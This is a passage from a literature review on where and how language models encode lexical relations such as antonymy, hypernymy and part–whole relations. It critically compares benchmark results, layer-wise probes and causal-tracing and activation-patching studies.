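| | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Holonymy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
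| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Trained classifier | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Random guessing | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

No model averaged above 0.5, with or without examples. The 17 models did very badly on holonymy, getting both answers right for an average of 3% of pairs, or 4% when the prompt included five worked examples. When a model gave two consistent but wrong answers to a holonym pair, it most often mistook the relation for hypernymy, as if a wheel were a kind of car.

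It is less clear whether the models lack knowledge of part-whole relations. GPT-5.6 Luna almost never answered "holonym", although it was the correct answer about one time in nine, so the model may be avoiding the label. The researchers tried plainer wording ("a whole that contains Sense A as a part") on one model, Gemma 4 (26B), and its accuracy barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.437. But this figure pools all the relations, so it could hide a change in holonymy. The classifier's 0.31 shows that the glosses contain usable information, but the classifier learned from many labelled pairs, while the language models saw at most five.

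The study gives weaker evidence that antonymy is easier than hypernymy. On average, the models got both answers right for 50% of antonym pairs without examples and 73% with them, compared with 22% and 18% for hypernym pairs. However, a model that always answers "antonym" gets every antonym pair right. EuroMoE, a small model, nearly did this, choosing "antonym" 99% of the time when given examples. F1 penalises such overuse, but probably too heavily when there are so few antonym pairs. A model that recognised all 78 and mislabelled just 2% of the other pairs as antonyms would score about 0.72. Antonymy therefore looks easier than hypernymy by the share of pairs answered correctly but not by F1, while holonymy comes last on both measures.

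This task has no human score, so nobody knows how hard it is. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the scores. This setting is more relevant to questions about layers, because most layer-by-layer experiments also study an answer the model gives immediately.

### Is the car a part of the wheel?

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, studied the part–whole relation in GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They took about 1,000 word pairs from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and about 1,000 more from an experiment in which people listed the features of common objects.

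They first asked direct questions, such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" Whenever a model answered correctly, they swapped the words and asked "Is the car a part of the wheel?" They counted a model as knowing a pair only if it got both questions right, which catches models that say yes whenever two words are related. In another version, the model judged statements true or false.

The models mostly did well on the direct questions. On the full criterion, GPT-4's score on the ConceptNet pairs fell to 69% with questions and 66% with statements, and the two Llama models scored around chance or much lower. All three models did worse on the ConceptNet pairs than on those from people's feature lists, perhaps because ConceptNet includes more technical parts.

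The models did far better when they had to produce parts themselves. GPT-4 listed 14 parts per object on average, and the Llama chat model listed six. Checking by hand, the researchers judged 97.5% of a large sample of GPT-4's parts and 92.9% of the Llama model's to be correct. They then ran the two-way test on these parts. GPT-4 passed the test for 81% of its own parts with questions and 75% with statements, while the Llama model failed for a large majority.

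These lists suggest that Llama models know more about parts than Llama-3-8B's score of 0.08 implies. A list allows many answers, and a human judge accepts any real part, whereas the sentence-completion test accepts only a few listed words, and one of them must be the model's very next prediction. The two tests also used different Llama models, but the difference in method probably matters more.

A model may also fail a question because it handles instructions badly, so Proietti and Lenci ran another test on the Llama models that required no answer. They compared the probability each model gave to "The wheel is a part of the car" with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the nouns swapped. The true sentence was more probable in about 75% of cases. With random pairs, such as *zebra* and *table*, neither order was clearly more probable. Proietti and Lenci note that the models did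 better on this test than on the questions, but it is also easier to pass by guessing. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time here and only 25% of the time in the two-way test, which requires two correct answers.

Proietti and Lenci call this partial mastery "quasi-semantic" competence. The models produce the right parts and often accept true statements about them, but they don't reliably infer that if a wheel is part of a car, the car is not part of the wheel. Proietti and Lenci suggest that statistics about words may support only a shallow notion of parthood. This is weak evidence of a lasting limit, since two of the three models are small and all three are now old.

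### A direction for parthood

Proietti and Lenci also looked for the relation in the vectors of the two Llama models. If a model represents "part of" in a general way, the step from *car* to *wheel* should resemble the step from *tree* to *leaf*. They averaged these steps over *n* pairs to get a direction,

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(part) − *v*(whole)]

where *v* is a word's vector, after a rescaling that removes correlations between dimensions. They then took the dot product of *d* with each pair's own step, leaving that pair out of the average. A large positive value means that the pair follows the common direction, and a value near zero means that it is unrelated to it.

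The search mostly failed. Around 70% of the real pairs had positive values, but only 10–14% scored higher than every random pair. Proietti and Lenci then computed separate directions for the parts of vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds. Pairs aligned strongly with the direction for their own category (average values of 32 to 44) and hardly at all with the others (−2 to 9). They conclude that the models encode category-specific versions of parthood rather than one general relation.

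Even the success within categories may have little to do with parts. The vehicle direction came from 51 pairs that used only seven vehicles, so many of the steps subtract the same vector, such as the one for *car*. Those steps would resemble one another even if the parts were random words. Leaving out one pair doesn't solve this, because other pairs with the same vehicle remain. A fairer test would keep the seven vehicles and replace their parts with unrelated words.

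The vectors also came from the model's input and output embedding tables, where *wheel* has the same vector in every sentence. The middle layers could still build a general part–whole representation from context, which this analysis would not detect.

### Unequal knowledge and layer profiles

None of these studies measured retrieval layer by layer, but their results affect how to interpret studies that do. If a model knows antonyms much better than wholes, the two relations can have different layer profiles even when the same layers retrieve both.

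Suppose the probability of the right answer rises steadily between layers 10 and 20 for both relations, but reaches 0.8 for antonyms and only 0.2 for wholes. A researcher who counts an answer as retrieved once its probability reaches 0.1 will place retrieval at layer 12 for antonyms and layer 15 for wholes. This difference comes entirely from the final probability of the right answer, which is higher for antonyms. Dividing each curve by its final value would remove the difference, because both curves reach half their final value at layer 15.

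Real curves are messier, and rescaling a weak one magnifies its noise. Keeping only the pairs a model gets right helps, but the model may still give *cold* a much higher probability than *car*. A better comparison would match antonym and part–whole items on the final probability of the answer, and would also compare familiar and obscure pairs within one relation. If obscure antonyms appear as late as obscure wholes, familiarity explains the delay better than the relation does.

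High scores can also mislead. In the probing experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026), a baseline of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, beat all three language models on antonymy. The two words alone were apparently enough to identify many pairs as opposites, so an early peak for antonymy does not necessarily indicate retrieval.

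## Layer-wise probes: where a relation can be read

To study depth, researchers train a probe at each layer to identify the relation between two words and compare the probes' accuracies. In the most direct study of this kind for lexical relations, Diera and Scherp conclude that the information is diffuse but peaks in the middle layers. Their figures support the claim that it is diffuse much better than the claim that it peaks in the middle layers.

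### Training and scoring a probe

Diera and Scherp tested Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers). For a pair such as *dog* and *animal*, the procedure on Llama goes like this:

1. They put the words into three neutral sentences: "The word dog relates to animal", "dog and animal are connected" and "Consider dog and animal together".
2. They run the model on each sentence and record the vector at every token after every layer. They also record what attention and the MLP each contribute.
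3. They average the vectors over all the tokens, so that each layer gives one vector of 4,096 numbers per sentence.
4. For each layer, they train a classifier with five possible labels: synonym, antonym, hypernym, hyponym and random. The classifier learns a weight for each of the 4,096 numbers and each label, adds up the weighted numbers and chooses the label with the highest total.
5. They test the classifier on pairs that share no words with the training pairs, which prevents lexical leakage.

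With 1,000 random pairs added to the 4,000 from WordNet, this makes 15,000 sentences. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The test on new words matters because the classifier has about as many weights per label as there are training pairs, so it could fit almost any labelling of those pairs. If probes do better on Llama than on the smaller models, part of the reason may be that Llama's vectors are longer than theirs (512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 768 in GPT-2).

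Averaging over tokens makes the classifier simple, but it hides which token carried the information. A high score at layer 15 could come from the vector at *dog*, at *animal* or at a word like *together*.

### Four relations in three models

The table shows the probes' accuracy for each kind of pair, first averaged over all layers and then at the best layer.

| Pairs | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
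|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Hyponyms | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Hypernyms | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Random | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.93 |

In all three models Diera and Scherp tested, antonymy is the easiest relation and hyponymy the second easiest. They describe a stable order in which hypernymy comes next and synonymy last, but on Llama these two are practically tied at their best layers, and synonymy is ahead on average. They did not test part–whole relations.

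The near-perfect score for antonyms may be partly due to spelling. Many of WordNet's antonym pairs differ only by a prefix, as *happy* and *unhappy* do, and a probe could learn to recognise a negative prefix on a repeated stem. Using different words for training and testing doesn't prevent this, because *un-* appears in both sets. A separate score for pairs like *hot* and *cold*, which share no stem, would show how much the prefixes help.

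The probes identified the relations best from the full residual stream. On Llama, they did slightly better with the MLP's contribution alone than with attention's, while in the smaller models they did mostly equally well with either. Diera and Scherp also tried a simpler measure, the cosine similarity between two words' vectors (how closely they point in the same direction). After the embedding layer, it hardly distinguished synonyms from antonyms in any model, although the probes could. Two words can therefore have very similar vectors that still differ in a way that identifies them as opposites.

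Hypernymy and hyponymy differ only in direction, so Diera and Scherp also swapped the two words in each pair and exchanged the labels. On Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs originally labeled as hypernyms and from 0.89 to 0.65 for those originally labeled as hyponyms. The smaller models showed the same pattern, with drops of 0.08–0.09 and 0.24–0.29. These scores are higher than those in the table, probably because this test used only hypernym, hyponym and random pairs.

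The probes use word order to some extent. A probe that did not use it would give a pair the same label in both orders and be right at most once, so its two accuracies could not add up to more than 1. On Llama, they add up to 1.69 and 1.54. This assumes that the two accuracies in each sum come from the same layer, which may not be true.

Diera and Scherp infer that the models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. But a probe with a slight preference for the label "hyponym" would produce the same asymmetry, because the correct label for a swapped hyponym pair is "hypernym", and the probes found that label less often in the main test. It is also uncertain which direction did better, because the paper's example of a hypernym pair is *dog–animal* in one place and *animal–dog* in another.

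### Does the signal peak in the middle?

The claim about middle layers rests largely on a statistic called the centre of mass. If *a*(ℓ) is the accuracy at layer ℓ and the model has *L* layers, numbered from 0 to *L* − 1, then

centre of mass = Σ ℓ · *a*(ℓ) / Σ *a*(ℓ)

Dividing the result by *L* − 1 gives a relative depth. The formula is that of a centre of mass, with accuracy as the weight. Diera and Scherp found centres near 0.5 for every relation in every model.

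A flat curve also gives 0.5. If accuracy is the same at every layer, it cancels out of the fraction, leaving the average layer number, which is halfway up. This is true whether the accuracy is 0.98 or chance.

The accuracy-weighted centre stays near the middle of the model even when the best layers are all at the top. Suppose a 12-layer model has an accuracy of 0.50 at layers 0 to 8 and 0.55 at layers 9 to 11, the last quarter of the model. The accuracies sum to 6.15 and the layer numbers, weighted by accuracy, sum to 34.5, so the centre is at layer 5.61, a relative depth of 0.51. Subtracting the guessing accuracy of 0.20 from each layer's accuracy raises the relative depth only to 0.52.

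Given the average and best accuracies in the table, the centre of mass had to be near the middle layer, wherever the information was. For hypernymy on Llama, the average accuracy (0.66) is 88% of the best (0.75). The most top-heavy curve with those two values would have an accuracy of zero in the lowest 12% of layers and 0.75 in all the others, and even that unrealistic curve has its centre at about 0.56. The limits for the other relations and models are even closer to 0.5.

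The peaks are better evidence about depth, but they do not identify a single depth. For the four relations, the best layer's accuracy exceeds the average by 0.02 to 0.09, and the accuracies have margins of error of about 0.03. Since the peak is the highest of up to 32 noisy scores, some gap would appear even if true accuracy were the same at every layer. Diera and Scherp report that the peaks fall at different depths in no consistent order, with broad confidence intervals for peak depth, and they say that there are no unique "relation layers".

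However, a flat curve is not evidence against a retrieval zone. The probe receives both words, so it may have enough information to classify many pairs from the first layer onwards, and retrieval in a particular band of layers could then barely change the curve.

A better statistic would measure where accuracy rises. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained a series of probes on BERT, each with access to one more layer than the last. They then computed an "expected layer",

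*E* = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

where Δ(ℓ) is the gain in score from adding layer ℓ, and both sums start at layer 1. This ignores whatever a probe can already read from the input embeddings. If the series of probes scored 0.50 up to layer 8 and 0.55 from layer 9, as in the 12-layer example, the whole gain would come at layer 9 and the expected relative depth would be 0.82.

Diera and Scherp cite Tenney and colleagues' paper as an earlier report that lexical semantics emerges in the middle layers. But the paper's closest task was to classify the relation between two nouns in a sentence, and the information for that task was spread across nearly the whole network. The paper's results also depend heavily on the measure used. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains on many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but a probe that learned how much weight to put on each layer put most of it on layers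 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think shallow cues settle the easy cases early, while harder cases need the higher layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, likewise propose looking for the layers where information emerges, rather than the usual practice of looking for the layers with the highest scores.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, probed Llama 2 for the meaning a word has in its context and found it mainly in the lower layers, while the higher layers serve to predict the next word. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) puts their peak at about layers 6 to 8 of 32. This undermines the idea that lexical semantics in general belongs in the middle layers, but it doesn't refute a middle peak for relations, because recognising antonyms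 or hypernyms is a different task.

One of Diera and Scherp's own tests produced a far less even curve. They applied the Llama probes trained on the original three sentences to a new sentence, "dog occurs with animal", and to the bare words "dog animal". They report the following accuracies, averaged over the relations.

| Input | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.72 | 0.84 |
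| New sentence | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Bare words | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Diera and Scherp conclude that the models represent relations in much the same way whatever the prompt. But with the new sentence, the best layer is 0.45 above the average. This could mean that a few layers hold the information in a form that can still be read when the wording changes, which would be the study's strongest sign of a band.

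Biased probes could also explain these scores. The accuracy for a relation is probably the share of its own pairs that the probe labels correctly. If the new wording makes the probes unreliable, one layer's probe might label nearly every pair an antonym, and another's might label nearly every pair a synonym. Each relation would then have a layer with a score close to 1, even if no layer's probe could distinguish the relations. Counting how often each layer's probe gives each label would show whether this happened.

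### Changing the probe's answer

Diera and Scherp also changed the models' vectors to see how the probes' answers changed. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here one of 32,768. For each relation, they picked the features with the largest weights in a linear probe, 256 on Llama and 296 on the smaller models.

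To test sufficiency, they added these features to the vectors of random pairs and measured how many more of those pairs the probe then assigned to the relation. To test necessity, they set the features to zero in pairs that had the relation and counted how often the probe stopped predicting the correct label. They removed the "random" label in both tests, so the probe could only predict one of the four relations. The table shows the results for Llama.

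| Relation | Random pairs that switch to it (net) | Pairs that lose the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 |

On GPT-2, the figures never exceeded 0.09 for adding features and 0.14 for removing them, but on Pythia they reached 0.25 and 0.21. Diera and Scherp see hypernymy as redundantly encoded, because adding its features has a large effect and removing them a small one, while they think hyponymy depends on a more compact set. The last column only modestly supports this contrast (0.35 against 0.41). The probe's margin for the correct relation over its closest rival supports it more strongly, falling by 0.18 standardised units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy.

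These experiments measure only the probe, although they resemble causal tests of the model. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum, so removing the features with the largest weights is bound to change it. Diera and Scherp found that removing randomly chosen features had less than a tenth of the effect, but random features usually have small weights, so this difference is mostly to be expected too. They explicitly make no claim about the words the model produces, and it could still complete "The opposite of hot is" exactly as before.

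The results also don't show how the effect varies from layer to layer, because each model's figures come from the layer where adding or removing features had the largest effect on the probe's margin.

### Six relations, including parts and wholes

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao and colleagues cover all six relations and compare three types of model. ModernBERT fills in blanks, Llama 3.1 8B writes from left to right, and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps. The baseline uses fixed word vectors from fastText.

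Their probe takes the vectors of the two words separately. Its score for a relation *r* is

*z*(*r*) = *e*(*w*)ᵀ *W*(*r*) *e*(*v*)

where *e*(*w*) and *e*(*v*) are the two words' vectors and *W*(*r*) is a table of weights for that relation. The formula multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, weights each product and adds them all up. For a fixed first word, such as *car*, this amounts to choosing a direction in the vector space. If the model represents parts in the way the probe assumes, *wheel* and *door* should lie further along the "part" direction for *car* than *animal* does.

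With vectors of 4,096 numbers, each table has nearly 17 million weights, so the probe has far more freedom than Diera and Scherp's. That makes the control with random vectors important. On Llama, the probe has an F1 score of 0.49 for hypernymy, but a probe trained on random vectors gets about half that only because hypernyms are common in the data. The scores below are the probe's score minus the control's.

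| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Synonymy is again at or near the bottom, but antonymy has fallen from first place to second last on Llama, the model both studies used. Several differences in design could explain this:

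- Diera and Scherp put both words in one sentence, where the model can compare them. Cao and colleagues take the two words from different sentences, so only the probe can.
- Diera and Scherp include verbs and adjectives, while Cao and colleagues use only nouns, which leaves out most of the familiar opposites.
- Cao and colleagues have so few antonym pairs that the probe has little to learn from, and F1 penalises false antonym labels heavily. Diera and Scherp use equal numbers and report accuracy.
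- The table by Cao and colleagues shows results for the last layer. Diera and Scherp's highest figures come from whichever layer was best for each relation.

The last difference could matter a great deal for Llama. If a left-to-right model uses its top layers to predict the next word, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the final vector at *hot* may contain more about what could follow *hot* than about *hot* itself. The low scores might then reflect the choice of layer as much as the model's knowledge.

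Cao and colleagues also tested direction, giving credit only when the probe labelled a pair correctly in both orders. On Llama, scores exceeded the control by almost the same amount for hypernymy (0.18) and hyponymy (0.17). This counts against Diera and Scherp's view that the model represents one direction much better than the other. The margin for part–whole pairs was only 0.07, so the probe could often recognise a part–whole pair in one order but rarely in both.

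To find out what the probes rely on, Cao and colleagues removed information from the vectors and trained new probes. They hid the word but kept its context in some vectors, and in others disrupted attention so that the context no longer contributed properly. For hypernymy on Llama, losing the word lowered the probe's score by 0.17, and losing the context lowered it by 0.06. On ModernBERT, losing the context lowered the score more than losing the word did (0.15 against 0.11). One passage in the paper reverses this pattern, but the tables and the abstract agree with each other.

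The Llama result is relevant to depth because a probe that relies on word identity can do well from the earliest layers.

In an appendix, Cao and colleagues repeat the experiment at other depths. They divide each model's layers into four groups (lower, mid-lower, mid-upper and upper) and average the vectors within each group. This lets them compare models with 28 and 32 layers, but each group in Llama covers eight layers. The comparison could show that holonymy is easier to read in one quarter of the model than in another, but not whether a band spans three layers or eight, or whether two relations peak at opposite ends of the same group. Cao and colleagues draw no conclusion about a retrieval band from it.

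### Curves with more than one peak

Describing depth with a single number also makes sense only if the curve has a single peak. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, a preprint, the independent researcher Henry (2026) reports that it often does not. He studied seven concepts in 35 models: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. None of these is a usual lexical relation. Negation is the closest, but it concerns whether a text contains a negated statement, not whether two words are opposites.

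For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without training a probe, he measured how far apart the two groups of vectors were at each layer:

*S*(ℓ) = distance between the group averages / typical spread within the groups

He then cut the curve at its low points, so that each zone contained one peak. Each concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order had peaks 17% and 50% of the way through the layers. In OPT-2.7B, a model from Meta, causation had peaks at 3%, 12% and 72%.

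Peak depth would record only one of the peaks for causation in OPT-2.7B. A centre of mass could fall in a dip between peaks, where the concept is harder to detect than at any of them. If antonymy also had separate peaks, an early one from word association and a later one from processing the sentence, neither statistic would show that there were two.

The number of peaks depends heavily on what counts as one. Henry's detector accepts a peak that rises above its surroundings by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum. At that threshold, it found ten peaks for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL, but at 10% it found seven. The first version of the preprint reported an average of 3.4 zones, which Henry corrected to 2.20 after rebuilding the data. None of his seven predictions about the zones held up, including one that concepts would form in a similar order in different models. He also expected early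 peaks to reflect individual words and later ones to reflect combinations of words, but a small test found no difference. His work is a good reason to publish whole curves for lexical relations, though it provides a weak basis for predicting their shape.

### Limits of probing

A low probe score doesn't show that a layer lacks the information, because the probes described here detect fairly simple patterns and a model can store information in a form they miss. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) reports that in modern language models, information about which word is present is mostly in the early layers and becomes increasingly nonlinear deeper in the network. A linear probe's accuracy could therefore fall in the upper layers even though the information is still there. Cao and colleagues raise a similar possibility for synonymy, where their probes did badly, and recommend trying nonlinear probes.

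Two layers can get equal probe scores without containing the same information, because researchers train a new probe at each layer. A probe at layer 2 might recognise antonyms by their prefixes while one at layer 20 uses something closer to oppositeness, and both could be right 75% of the time. Researchers could partly check for this by applying the layer-2 probe to layer 20. If its accuracy fell sharply, the two layers would at least encode the information in different forms.

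All the relation probes in these studies also receive both words, so they measure recognition rather than retrieval. A closer test of retrieval would train a probe to identify *cold* from the last-token vector of the prompt "The opposite of hot is", before *cold* appears. The prompt "Another word for hot is" could again control for word association, but neither result would show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

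## Causal interventions: changing activations to find the layers that matter

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change one of the model's internal vectors while it processes a prompt and measure how its answer changes. These experiments give better evidence than probes about where retrieval happens, but the layers they identify depend a good deal on how researchers change the vector.

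### Causal tracing and the indirect effect

The causal tracing method of Meng and colleagues compares a clean, a corrupted and a restored run. With invented numbers, it would work like this on an antonym prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The opposite of hot is" and gives *cold* a probability of 0.80.
2. In the corrupted run, noise in the vector for *hot* lowers the probability of *cold* to 0.10. Meng and colleagues use noise three times as large as the normal variation (the standard deviation) in the model's word vectors.
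3. In the restored run, the researcher puts back one clean vector, say the one at *hot* after layer 5, and the probability of *cold* rises to 0.45.

The total effect of the noise is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The indirect effect of the restored vector is the part of the probability that it brings back:

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35

Many researchers divide the indirect effect by the total effect, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* does. The result here is 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.5, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Dividing makes it easier to compare models or relations that differ in confidence. If a less confident model's probability fell from 0.40 to 0.05 and recovered to 0.225, its indirect effect would be half as large, but its normalised score would also be 0.5.

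The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and position and averages the results over many prompts. These averages can hide large differences between prompts. If some antonym pairs recovered best at layer 5, others at layer 10 and others at layer 15, the average could show a broad band that fits none of them. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the calculation and found a less stable pattern than Meng and colleagues reported.

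Causal tracing is one form of activation patching. Other forms can take the replacement vector from a different prompt. For example, a researcher could take a vector from "The opposite of big is", put it into "The opposite of hot is" and see whether the answer changes from *cold* to *small*.

### Birds, dogs, organs and cars

Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, used causal tracing in an early comparison of taxonomic and part–whole knowledge. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate roughly 122,000 short facts about 34 concepts. The 14 taxonomic concepts are levels of biological classification, from the American crow and the domestic dog up to all organisms with complex cells. The 20 part–whole concepts are 11 human organ systems and nine car systems, such as the brakes and the exhaust.

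They traced these facts in three sizes of GPT-2, using only those that the model completed correctly. GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completed 20–23% of each set correctly. They then looked for the MLP layer with the largest average effect at the last token of the subject, and the attention layer with the largest effect at the end of the prompt.

| Strongest layer in GPT-2 XL | Taxonomy (14 concepts) | Part–whole (20 concepts) |
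|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 4 or 5 | 6 | 14 |
| MLP layers 14 to 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Another MLP layer | 1 | 4 |
| Attention layers 27 to 30 | 13 | 19 |

In the attention results, a single band of layers seems to matter for both kinds of knowledge. The MLP results suggest that part–whole knowledge is in lower layers than taxonomic knowledge, and layer 5 alone has the strongest effect for half of all the concepts. But the largest MLP effects were only 0.03 to 0.14, with very wide confidence intervals. If a concept's curve has two peaks of similar height, a little noise can move its maximum from layer 15 to layer 5.

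Burger and colleagues therefore also compared the full layer rankings for different concepts, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. In GPT-2 XL, the average correlation was 0.79 between birds and dogs (both taxonomic), 0.66 between organs and cars (both part–whole), and 0.55 to 0.62 between a taxonomic set and a part–whole set. This hints at a difference between the two relations, but the difference practically disappeared in GPT-2 Medium, where the correlations between all pairs of sets were 0.88 to 0.91. Burger and colleagues conclude that related categories depend on similar layers but that individual concepts have no distinct region.

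The larger problem is that hardly any of the example facts state a relation between a part and a whole. The examples include "Hypoxia results from insufficient oxygen" and "The phrenic nerve controls the diaphragm's movement for breathing". These facts concern things that belong to a system of parts, but the model can complete them without naming a part or a whole. The comparison is therefore between facts about animals and facts about bodies and cars.

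Some items may not require factual recall. One example that Burger and colleagues gave GPT as a guide was "The first bronchi to branch from the trachea are the right and left main", with the answer *bronchi*, which a model can produce by copying a word from the prompt. If many of the generated facts are like this, the traces partly show where GPT-2 copies words. This might help explain why the rankings for all four sets correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.36) with the ranking for the facts Meng and colleagues used.

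### Specific and general concepts

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, asked whether models store specific concepts in lower layers than general ones. They took nouns for animals, foods and trees from WordNet and used the language model Grok-3 to arrange them in hierarchies. They then tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the final dataset of 241 concepts and 892 prompts.

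For example, the researchers give a model "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric" and store the vector at *turmeric* after each layer. They then give it "The color of a cherry is" and replace the vector at *cherry* with the *turmeric* vector from the same layer. If that vector encodes the spice's colour, the model's score for *yellow* should rise.

The researchers defined each noun's depth as a weighted average of the layer numbers for the five layers where the score rose most. They then averaged the depths of the nouns under each concept and compared each general concept with the more specific ones directly below it.

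Almeida and colleagues report that, in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and category, the specific concept was at the lower depth in roughly 61–78% of comparisons. The other six range from 22% for trees in Llama-2-7B to 89% for trees in Gemma-2-9B. The average of all 18 is about 66%, compared with 50% by chance. The tendency was statistically significant in 14 or 16 combinations, depending on the test. Almeida and colleagues found no consistent order when they patched single attention heads instead of whole layers.

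These percentages reflect only which concept comes first. A specific concept half a layer below a general one counts as much as one ten layers below, so specific and general concepts could still be in the same band of layers. Word frequency may also affect the order. Almeida and colleagues found that the two were related in half of the animal and food combinations they checked.

The experiment also doesn't establish what the patched vector contributes. In the *turmeric* example, the answer *yellow* already appears in the sentence that defines the spice. Attention can copy *yellow* to the position of *turmeric*, and the measured layer would then be where the copied word arrives rather than where the model retrieves a fact about turmeric. Other prompts avoid this problem, such as "A round bread with a hole is called Bagel" with the answer *brown*. Another weakness is that the measure counts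 any rise in the score for *yellow*, even if the scores for *red* and *green* rise just as much.

Like Burger and colleagues, they tested properties of things within a hierarchy. A more direct test of hypernymy would be to patch the vector for *hammer* into "A cherry is a kind of" and see whether *tool* becomes more likely relative to *fruit*.

### Layers a fact can do without

Hochman and colleagues tested whether retrieving a fact depends on a run of neighbouring layers. They used 2,000 factual prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

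The first experiment tested how early the model can stop updating the subject's vector. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the vector at *Angela Merkel* was taken from one layer and used unchanged in all the layers above. The earliest layer at which the model still answered *German* was 4.6 on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

Next, they searched for layers the model could skip. They passed Merkel's vector around a group of layers and gave those layers the vectors for Bill Gates instead. If the answer remained *German*, the group was unnecessary. The shortest chains they found averaged 5.9 layers in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the input embedding as a layer.

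The paper's title calls retrieval non-contiguous, which fits Qwen much better than Llama. At least one layer was missing from the chain in 79% of Qwen's cases but only 33% of Llama's. The other two thirds of Llama's chains were unbroken runs of low layers, which is close to what a retrieval zone would look like.

The evidence for redundancy is stronger. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the chain to end at a higher layer, they found a different working chain for 80% of Llama's facts and 83% of Qwen's. These alternatives ended at layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen, on average. The model could therefore still retrieve a fact if the low layers that normally retrieve it were damaged. They caution that the model may not use the alternatives without intervention.

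The vector at the end of the chain was also not always enough to retrieve the answer. In 44.5% of Llama's cases, it did not produce the right answer when the layers below it contained information about the wrong person. These layers were apparently also passing information about Merkel to later words in the prompt.

The layers that mattered varied by relation. Retrieving a place's continent sometimes required fewer layers than retrieving a company's headquarters, but the order of the relations differed between the two models. This gives little support to the idea that some relations are always deeper than others.

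### The relation arrives before the word

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) studied the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The experiment used 171 prompts of eight kinds, including capitals, past tenses, plurals and antonyms. The 12 antonym prompts had the form "The opposite of X is".

To find the layer at which the relation takes effect, Agarwal took the vector at the last token of "The official language of France is" and substituted it into "The capital of France is" at the same layer. If the answer changed from *Paris* to *French*, the vector at that layer already controlled the relation. To find the layer at which the country takes effect, Agarwal took the vector from "The capital of Japan is" instead and counted a success if the answer changed to *Tokyo*. The table shows the layer at which each kind of replacement first succeeded in more than 40% of cases.

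| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Country or other word takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

In a second experiment, Agarwal put the final vector from the prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. In middle layers, the usual answer was *French*, which combines the relation from the first prompt with the country from the second. In late layers, it was *Japanese*. The answer switched within two layers of the point where the country took effect in the first experiment.

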